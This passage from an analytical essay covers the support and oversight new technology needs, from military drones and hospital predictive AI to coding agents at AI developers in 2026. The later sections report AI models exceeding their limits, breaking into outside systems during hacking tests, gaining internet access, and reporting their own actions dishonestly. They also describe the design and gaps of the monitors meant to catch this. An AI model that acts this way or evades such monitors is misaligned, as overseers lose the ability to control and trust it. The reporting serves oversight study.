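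One naval case comes closer to a rejection for lack of support. During fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler, whose source is a single officer, attributes the delay to missing doctrine and training. The captain may also simply have wanted to avoid changing the ship's software while under missile attack, and the delay was sensible in either case.

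### Engineers, technicians and their careers

Officials who manage some of the government's most advanced AI told GAO that results depend more on the quality of the supplier's service than on the model. The engineers who adapt and correct a system are therefore part of its support chain. Maven brought computer scientists, software engineers, testers, security specialists and product managers into joint teams that meet weekly and deliver improvements to users in 90-day rounds.

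The Army's 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person workshop, the Lightning Lab, that builds and tests drones. Few combat units have anything similar. This is promising because the people who repair the drones can talk to the people who fly them, but 13 people can serve only a small part of a division with more than 10,000 soldiers.

The Army has also created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians. Steckler expects the officer path to produce too few people because it requires graduate-level study. He also notes that the Army will not assign the technicians to any unit smaller than a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers, so a company with a broken drone would have to ask a technician several levels above it for help. He wants the Army to train AI specialists on the same scale as aviation and intelligence specialists.

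Hiring from outside is difficult as well. The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, including people with specialist knowledge, while trying to recruit engineers whom technology companies also wanted. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that institutional barriers keep out willing candidates.

The people the forces train need a reason to stay. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* recommends giving the service's senior AI leader a term of six to ten years. That is long enough to see a system through several versions, though far shorter than the 34 years Rickover spent with the Navy's reactors. Participants in the Army's AI Scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, which gives ambitious officers a reason to avoid it.

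## Clinical AI in hospitals

About 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, but only 58 percent of those monitored all or most of their models after installing them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from a national survey and counts older statistical scores as well as machine learning. More than nine in ten hospitals with such models used them to predict which inpatients would get worse, the most common use. Other models predict missed appointments or help with billing. Diagnostic models, which read images such as eye scans, need similar support.

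### What a hospital has to add

A predictive model needs a link to patients' records, which MYCIN lacked. The survey counted only models that ran inside the record software or opened from it, so these hospitals already had the link. The link can still fail unnoticed, for example if a laboratory changes the units of a test and the model calculates its scores from the wrong numbers.

The hospital also has to check the model on its own patients, who may differ from those in the developer's data. Staff can run the model for a while without showing doctors the scores, then compare its warnings with what happened. To estimate the share $s$ of sick patients that the model catches, with a margin of error $d$, they need roughly

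$$n \approx \frac{4\,s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

sick patients. For a model that catches about 80 percent, a margin of ten percentage points takes 64 of them. Suppose that four in every 100 patients admitted become seriously ill, and that patients stay four days on average. A 400-bed hospital that is three-quarters full will see 64 such patients in three weeks. A 24-bed hospital that is half full will need about a year and a half.

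Checking for bias takes longer because the hospital has to repeat the check for each group of patients. For a group that makes up a tenth of admissions, the large hospital would need seven months and the small one nearly 15 years. A small hospital therefore has to pool its data with others to check for bias.

Repeating these checks to catch drift becomes harder once doctors act on the model's warnings, because early treatment may prevent serious illness and make a correct warning look false. A sudden change in the number of alerts per day is a cruder sign of trouble, but even a small hospital can watch for it. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the model off, and the wards need a way of working without it.

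### The work of answering alerts

The biggest running cost may be the time of the people who respond. The staff hours needed per day are

$$H = m\,\big[D s + (N-D) f\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of inpatients, $D$ the number about to become seriously ill, $s$ the share of those that the model flags, $f$ the share of the others that it flags wrongly, and $m$ the hours it takes to answer one alert. Take the same 400-bed hospital on a day with 300 inpatients, three of whom are about to become seriously ill. A nurse spends 15 minutes on each alert, looking at the record and the patient. The error rates in the table are invented but realistic enough to show the problem.

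| Model | Sick patients flagged | Others flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are true | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As installed | 80% | 10% | 32 | 7% | 8 |
| With a stricter threshold | 65% | 5% | 17 | 12% | 4 |
| As installed, after drift | 80% | 20% | 62 | 4% | 15 |

A stricter threshold halves the work of checking alarms, but the model then misses about one sick patient a day instead of one every two days. If drift doubles the false alarms, staff have almost twice as much work and find no additional sick patients.

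Eight hours a day is about 2,900 hours a year, or the work of 1.6 full-time nurses. However, patients also get worse at night, and keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes about five full-time nurses. A 24-bed hospital with 12 patients would get roughly one alert a day and could hardly hire five nurses to answer it, so its ward nurses would have to do so on top of their other work.

### Cedars-Sinai gives up its order-entry system

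Hospitals had trouble with alerts long before they used machine learning. In October 2002, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles introduced Patient Care Expert, a program in which doctors entered orders for drugs and tests. It used fixed rules to warn them about unusual orders. In January 2003, several hundred doctors confronted management, and the hospital withdrew the $34 million system.

NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, a reprint of a 2005 Washington Post story, gives the fullest account and reports that the hospital's computerised physician order entry (CPOE) system lasted three months. KevinMD's *Surviving an EHR launch* (2015) reports that the hospital agreed to drop it within a month. Three months is more likely, because a news report from the time, reproduced in DocNotes' *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003), also dates the launch to October.

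Doctors complained most about time and alerts. Andrew Wachtel, a lung specialist, said that a task he used to finish in three minutes now took 30 to 40, which took up an extra five hours a day. His figures are consistent if he saw eight to eleven new patients a day. But another doctor timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that such complaints were exaggerated.

Stephen Uman, an infectious disease specialist, tried to order one gram of an antibiotic. The recommended dose was 928 milligrams, and he rounded up because pharmacies supplied the drug in multiples of 250. The program rejected the order. It also rejected drug names with small spelling mistakes, which nurses had always understood.

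The nurses had been correcting doses as well as spelling. For 20 years, one experienced doctor had ordered ten times the right dose of a drug, and each time a nurse had quietly changed it. When the program flagged the dose, he assumed the program was wrong. The paper system had relied on people who caught errors without telling the doctors, so some doctors did not know how much they needed the warnings.

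The hospital's data showed that doctors backed out of 35 percent of the orders that triggered an alert. Its medical director for information services took this as a sign that the program was preventing harm. The figure is probably an upper limit on the share of useful alerts, since it includes any sensible orders that doctors gave up on, as Uman might have done. The doctors rebelled even though the figure is far above the 7 percent in the table, so staff evidently also care about how much time each alert takes and whether it stops them from working.

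There were also safety problems. KevinMD describes a baby who received an anaesthetic for his circumcision a day early, though nobody identified any deaths. Hospital officials thought that much of the conflict was cultural, and younger doctors and full-time staff physicians accepted the system more readily. But the full-time physicians had no private practice to run, so they could more easily spare the extra time. Withdrawing the system seems reasonable. The hospital went back to paper and used extra staff to check orders two or three times.

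Order entry returned in March 2012. Darren Dworkin, the hospital's chief information officer, told HIStalk (2012) that use passed 90 percent on the first weekend and was still that high five months later. This time the hospital bought its software from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record systems. Doctors and nurses helped to choose and test it, and the hospital installed it in seven phases, with time between them to change course. It also held back most automatic warnings until doctors were used to the system. Dworkin's single piece of advice to other hospitals was to concentrate on training.

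The Washington Post story partly blamed the first failure on a "big bang" launch across the whole hospital. Order entry also started across the whole hospital at once in 2012, as the last of the seven phases, so a sudden launch cannot have caused the failure by itself. It is harder to tell whether better support or better software made the difference. Dworkin, who joined after the withdrawal, thought the original program "was not great software", and the hospital had both replaced it and improved the training. Computers had also become faster in the intervening nine years, and more doctors had grown up with them.

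### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses saved several weeks of normal-looking pictures before emailing them, then typically waited another one or two weeks for the results.

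Google's model could in principle give a result within ten minutes, and it was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory. Researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to see how nurses used it. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model rejected more than a fifth of the pictures as too poor to read. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses had to photograph dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

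At first, every patient with a rejected picture had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes thought the eyes were plainly healthy, and wasted time retaking or editing the pictures. The clinics also had to upload each picture for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said they could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

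Google changed the rule for rejected pictures during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review these pictures together with the patient's records, and referred only those who needed an examination. This spared patients unnecessary journeys but gave work back to the specialists the model was meant to relieve. Reviewing a fifth of the pictures instead of all of them would still save most of their time. The team also considered training nurses to judge borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope with poorer pictures, though neither would have fixed the internet connections.

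A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on patients in the national screening programme. The system caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists who read the same pictures, and gave about as many false alarms. This is good evidence that the model worked outside the laboratory, but its effect on care is less certain. A journal commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists open questions, including whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to follow up a referral and whether the system saves time for the people who grade pictures.

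The Thai project continued, unlike the one at Cedars-Sinai. By February 2025 the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, according to Google (2025). Google has also licensed it to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. That is an average of 600,000 a year, roughly the model's worldwide total by February 2025. The number of screenings is a poor measure of success because it does not show how many pictures were rejected or how many patients never reached a specialist.

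### How many hospitals check their models

The survey behind the figures of Chang and colleagues covered 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 replied, and the brief weights the answers to allow for the rest. The largest differences were between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems:

| In 2024 | Independent hospitals | System members |
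|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Of users, checked all or most models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Of users, checked all or most models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Of users, monitored all or most models after installation | 38% | 62% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked most of their models for accuracy rose by ten percentage points among hospitals in health systems and fell by three among independent hospitals, widening the gap between the two groups. The small fall may be due to chance, because the sample included 460 independent hospitals, of which perhaps 170 used predictive AI.

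Part of the gap may come from the question's wording. It asked about checks that used data "from your hospital or health system", so a hospital in a larger system could count a check done centrally on other hospitals' patients. Pooling patients this way solves the problem of small numbers, but the model may still work badly in one unusual hospital.

Other accounts of the same survey give lower figures. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota told Tradeoffs about a study in which 61 percent of hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. For the same year, Chang and colleagues report that 80 percent had tested at least one of their models for accuracy and 73 percent for bias, but that 63 and 44 percent had tested all or most of them. Nong's team apparently used something close to the stricter count, which is more useful because testing one model does not show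 whether the others are accurate or unbiased.

A hospital's finances seem to matter as well as its independence. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong's team found that local checks were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. Hospitals that can build models already employ people who can test them.

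In 2024, 15 percent of respondents did not know whether anyone checked their hospital's AI for accuracy, 21 percent did not know whether anyone checked it for bias, and 18 percent did not know whether anyone monitored it. Hardly any reported that nobody did these things. Respondents were typically chief information officers. If that officer does not know, the results of any check are probably not reaching the people who could act on them.

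### Who should supply the support

Suppliers of patient-record software are well placed to do much of the work of maintaining clinical AI. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record-software supplier. The supplier can see when the data format changes and can compare results across many customers. However, it cannot respond to alerts on the ward, and it has little commercial reason to report that its own model works badly.

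Regulators mostly act before a model reaches the hospital. Google's model rejected a fifth of the clinics' pictures, although it already had the European safety mark that Thailand accepted. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, warns that clearance does not ensure a system is ready for real-world use. European law will also require human oversight of high-risk AI, but hospitals will still have to find the staff to provide it.

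Most of the work therefore falls on the hospital. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) advises hospitals to set up oversight by several professions early, and describes model governance as an emerging priority for hospital boards. In the survey, 74 percent of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but if four groups can each assume that another will switch a model off, a hospital is worse off than with one named doctor. The survey question did not cover who had the authority to switch a model off.

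There are few estimates of what it costs to monitor clinical AI. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* cites a 2003 study that put the cost of installing an order-entry system at $7.9 million for an average hospital and the cost of running it at $1.34 million a year. Running costs would exceed the installation cost after about six years. A predictive model inside existing software should be much cheaper, but somebody still has to monitor it. If a half-time analyst costs $50,000 a year, a 20-hospital system pays $2,500 per hospital, while an independent hospital pays the whole amount. A shared service that sold monitoring to small hospitals would also spread the cost, and could pool their patient data to check for accuracy and bias.

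### Going without or going unmonitored

Hospitals with little support do both. Combining the survey's figures for use and monitoring gives a rough division:

| Of every 100 hospitals in 2024 | Independent | System members |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use predictive AI | 63 | 14 |
| Used it and monitored all or most models | 14 | 53 |
| Used it without monitoring most models, or did not know | 23 | 33 |

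The most common outcome among independent hospitals was to use no AI models. The survey did not cover their reasons, so some may have lacked a suitable product rather than the staff to support one. Use was 90 percent among customers of the largest record-software supplier and 50 percent among customers of all other suppliers, which suggests that the choice of software matters a great deal. Among hospitals that adopted the models, 62 percent of independent hospitals left most of their models unmonitored, compared with 38 percent of hospitals that belonged to a system.

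A third of hospitals that belong to health systems used predictive AI without knowingly monitoring most of it, so this is not only a problem of poor hospitals. Hospitals in systems also tend to be larger, so more patients may be exposed. Some of these models do little harm when they fail. Between 2023 and 2024, use grew fastest in billing and scheduling, where a bad prediction may waste an appointment. But the survey counts scheduling and sepsis models alike, and does not record whether patients were harmed.

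A 24-bed hospital has good reason to wait until a larger partner can check and monitor a model for it. While it waits, however, its patients go without warnings that might have helped them, and the American Hospital Association fears that unequal access to technology will lead to unequal care. The easiest improvements for hospitals that already use unchecked models are to count the alerts each day and to name one person who can switch the model off.

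## AI agents in companies and AI developers, 2025 to 2026

By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90 percent of the code changes at one mid-sized software company. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed by a colleague fell from 89 to 68 percent. The company had not added reviewers as fast as the tools added code. That year, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training or using their own systems until they had better ways to supervise those systems.

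### Why agents move work from doing to checking

A programmer checks much of her code while writing it, because she has to understand each line. If an agent writes the code, somebody has to read it to understand it. Most companies do this through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the shared code.

The number of changes that a team can finish in a week is

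$$n = \frac{T}{p + c}$$

where $T$ is the team's working hours, $p$ the hours a person spends producing one change and $c$ the hours a person spends checking it. A team with 350 hours that needs four hours to write a change and one to review it finishes 70 a week. If agents cut the four hours to half an hour of giving instructions, the team can finish 233. But reviewing now takes 233 hours instead of 70, or two thirds of everybody's time.

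Few programmers want to spend their week that way. If the team limits review to 70 hours and spends the other 280 instructing agents, it produces 560 changes and reviews each for seven and a half minutes. A manager who counts finished changes will prefer this arrangement.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

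The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use.

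Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the rise in output is more certain than its size.

Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, which could mean that developers were fixing old bugs or that the new code had more bugs.

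The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. The company used automated review to make up the difference, covering about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end. The table converts the percentages into counts, assuming that the starting shares applied in early 2025.

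| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers did more work than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved twice as many without comment. Some of the lost review may have been a formality, since half of all pull requests already passed without comment in early 2025.

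The company did not see a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found, or code that works but nobody at the company understands. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI tools, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

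### Review and releases elsewhere

Human review is less common elsewhere too, especially for code from people who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people running many agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work in early 2024, before such agents existed, so agents explain only part of the difference.

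*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Many open-source projects have only one or two active maintainers, so a low review rate is less surprising there than in a company. Contributors who owned little of the code also got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is more worrying, because these contributors are the least likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

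Coding activity has risen much more than releases of finished software as developers have adopted AI tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Coding activity rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30 percent.

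Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. AI speeds up the coding, but people still have to do other steps, and AI can replace little of that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of such a model is

$$Y = \left[a\,A^{-3} + (1-a)\,H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is the number of releases, $A$ the amount of coding and $H$ the human effort on everything else, all relative to their levels before AI. The exponent $-3$ follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Coding at 2.8 times its old level and releases at 1.3 times give a weight $a$ of about 0.57.

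With that weight, unlimited free code would raise releases by only 33 percent, barely more than AI has achieved already. If human effort on the other steps doubled, releases would reach 2.3 times their old level. The exact figures depend heavily on the equation's form, but they suggest a company with good agents would gain more from extra testers and reviewers than from a faster agent.

Customer demand can be a limit as well as checking. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, and more reviewers would not have brought those apps customers.

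### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI ran a limited internal trial of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff found that the model sometimes acted outside the limits they had set, and the company first responded by pausing access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), its existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something the user would have refused.

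Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. As with the second order-entry system at Cedars-Sinai, the company improved the product and its support at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

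In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume as security for that work improved.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI paused the work because of what the model might do.

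OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

During these weeks, engineers separated risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal systems. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the stronger models use tools. Simple detectors check everything the models produce and pass suspicious activity to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then supposed to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an agent could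 run for up to an hour after the system detects the problem.

Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, or one extra machine for every five. The Austrian army's plan for the air rifle needed a similar ratio, with one specially trained person for every six riflemen. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delayed training.

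The new safeguards soon failed when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The system speeds up only the shutdown itself, because somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

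OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for a different reason. In internal tests, the model reported its own actions less honestly than its predecessor and was more likely to proceed without permission. Better monitoring would not have fixed these defects in the model, just as more mechanics would not have made the Marines' robot mule quieter.

OpenAI itself is the source for most of this history. California's attorney general has sued the company, citing 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. No court has tested these claims yet, but the dates partly support them, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of this work only after the attack on Hugging Face.

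### Anthropic's pauses and its 150 engineers

Anthropic began strengthening its support before its own incidents came to light. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were using so many agents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security.

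Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. They had cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing internet traffic from the computing clusters by default, and made unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier to see.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments are the sets of tasks and automatic scoring on which models practise. Staff had been producing them faster than anybody could vet them, a review problem similar to the software company's. Anthropic found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after they were repaired. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

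This work did not cover most of the supervision of evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of old records.

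Anthropic then paused outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before the evaluations resumed, it deployed a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to commit to checking that their test environments were isolated before every evaluation, stating in every prompt what was off limits, and monitoring the evaluation in real time.

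By 31 August most training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or a better detector. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected signs of misbehaviour this severe, and described new tests for it. The 150 engineers had strengthened the parts of the support chain that Anthropic ran itself, but the incidents happened in a part it had left to others.

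### Safety cases and outside evaluators

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before starting further training runs for the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the developer to show that the system is safe, whereas under ordinary testing a launch often goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models instead encourages fast deployment.

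Apollo Research, a firm that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is examining four claims of this kind at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about internal use means little without the claim about detection. Suppose a model has made three attempts, and each has a 90 percent chance of being caught by monitors, independently of the others. The chance that all three went unnoticed is 0.1 percent. If monitors catch only 20 percent of attempts, that chance rises to 51 percent, and a clean record is very weak evidence that the model made no attempts.

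thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post, doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if companies carried it out in full. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI itself judges whether the evidence is good enough, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision. Rickover's office also designed and inspected the Navy's reactors, but it did not have to sell them.

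OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. This could help with another weakness of voluntary pauses, that a company waiting for its safeguards may lose customers to one that does not wait.

Outside evaluators could check AI companies' claims. OpenAI tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary.

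On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

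Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary.

The outside evaluators still have less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards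 for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Altman has therefore not yet kept his promise, though the November agreements clearly improve on the earlier arrangement of one researcher from each of two nonprofits for three weeks. METR's task seems the most useful, because OpenAI's safeguards failed in large training runs in September.

### Trained overseers in European law

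The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable that person to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

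Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act does not set how many overseers a system needs or how long each must spend on a decision. An employer could therefore appoint one well-trained person to oversee the rejection of thousands of job applications a day and argue that it had complied.

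These duties were due to start in August 2026, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Commission, which proposed the delay, argued that the technical standards supporting the law were late and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what would count as compliant, and might have had to redo the work later.

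Digital-rights groups objected that people would face decisions about jobs and credit without these protections for longer. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

The Commission's argument for delay is stronger for suppliers, who need standards to certify a product, than for users. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to train someone to question a hiring system and give that person authority to overrule it. The EU could have delayed the suppliers' duties and kept the original date for the users' duty to appoint trained overseers.

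The high-risk rules would not normally apply to a company's coding agents, so the software company that He and colleagues studied could leave a third of its changes without human review under either timetable.

### An agent runs without its oversight

Companies may keep using an AI agent without the support it needs, because an agent without a monitor or a trained supervisor carries on working, and its output may look the same as before. Missing support would have kept an air rifle out of use, because the rifle does not fire without compressed air and the soldier finds out at once.

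Anthropic has detectors meant to stop its models from helping anybody make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these detectors did not cover contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026. Many hospitals likewise use predictive models that nobody monitors.

Some hardware, like software, can run without supervision. An Austrian rifleman could fire without the trained corporal beside him, at least until the rifle broke, and a ship's reactor keeps running when an inspector is absent. Software can still stop for lack of support, since an agent needs computing power and a network connection. Both kinds of technology stop without inputs such as air or electricity, but can run without checks such as inspection or review. A company that rents an agent gets most of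 the inputs from the supplier but has to provide many of the checks itself.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that missing oversight can hold back an AI system. It did so there because managers decided to stop, usually after something had gone wrong. The software company's managers saw no rise in faults and kept going. Forecasts of how fast AI will spread should therefore not assume that a shortage of overseers will slow it.

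Engineers can design an agent so that it needs a working check in order to operate. Anthropic's new detector sits between the agent and its tools, and OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. If the agent cannot act while the monitor is down, a lapse in oversight stops it, just as an empty air reservoir stopped the air rifle. The Navy similarly barred any crew that failed its examination from running its reactor.

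A software company could block every change that no person has reviewed. The company that He and colleagues studied instead began to approve some changes automatically. If its reviewers could not have handled more changes than they did, requiring human review of every change would have limited output per developer in April 2026 to about 1.4 times the old level, instead of twice. Even under that rule, reviewers would have approved more than two thirds of the changes without commenting.

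## Explanations of rejection, tested against the cases

Economists usually say that organisations reject a working device because of the cost of the other changes it requires. Sociologists and political scientists put more weight on skills, on how easily an organisation can change, and on its members' pride in the work they already do. Each explanation fits some of the cases, which range from the air rifle to the AI agent, but none fits all of them.

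### The fixed cost of support

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied complements, which are investments that raise the return on each other. Let $V(d,s)$ be an organisation's gain, where $d$ is 1 if it buys a device and 0 if it does not, and $s$ is 1 if it builds the support and 0 if it does not. The device and its support are complements if

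$$V(1,1) - V(0,1) > V(1,0) - V(0,0)$$

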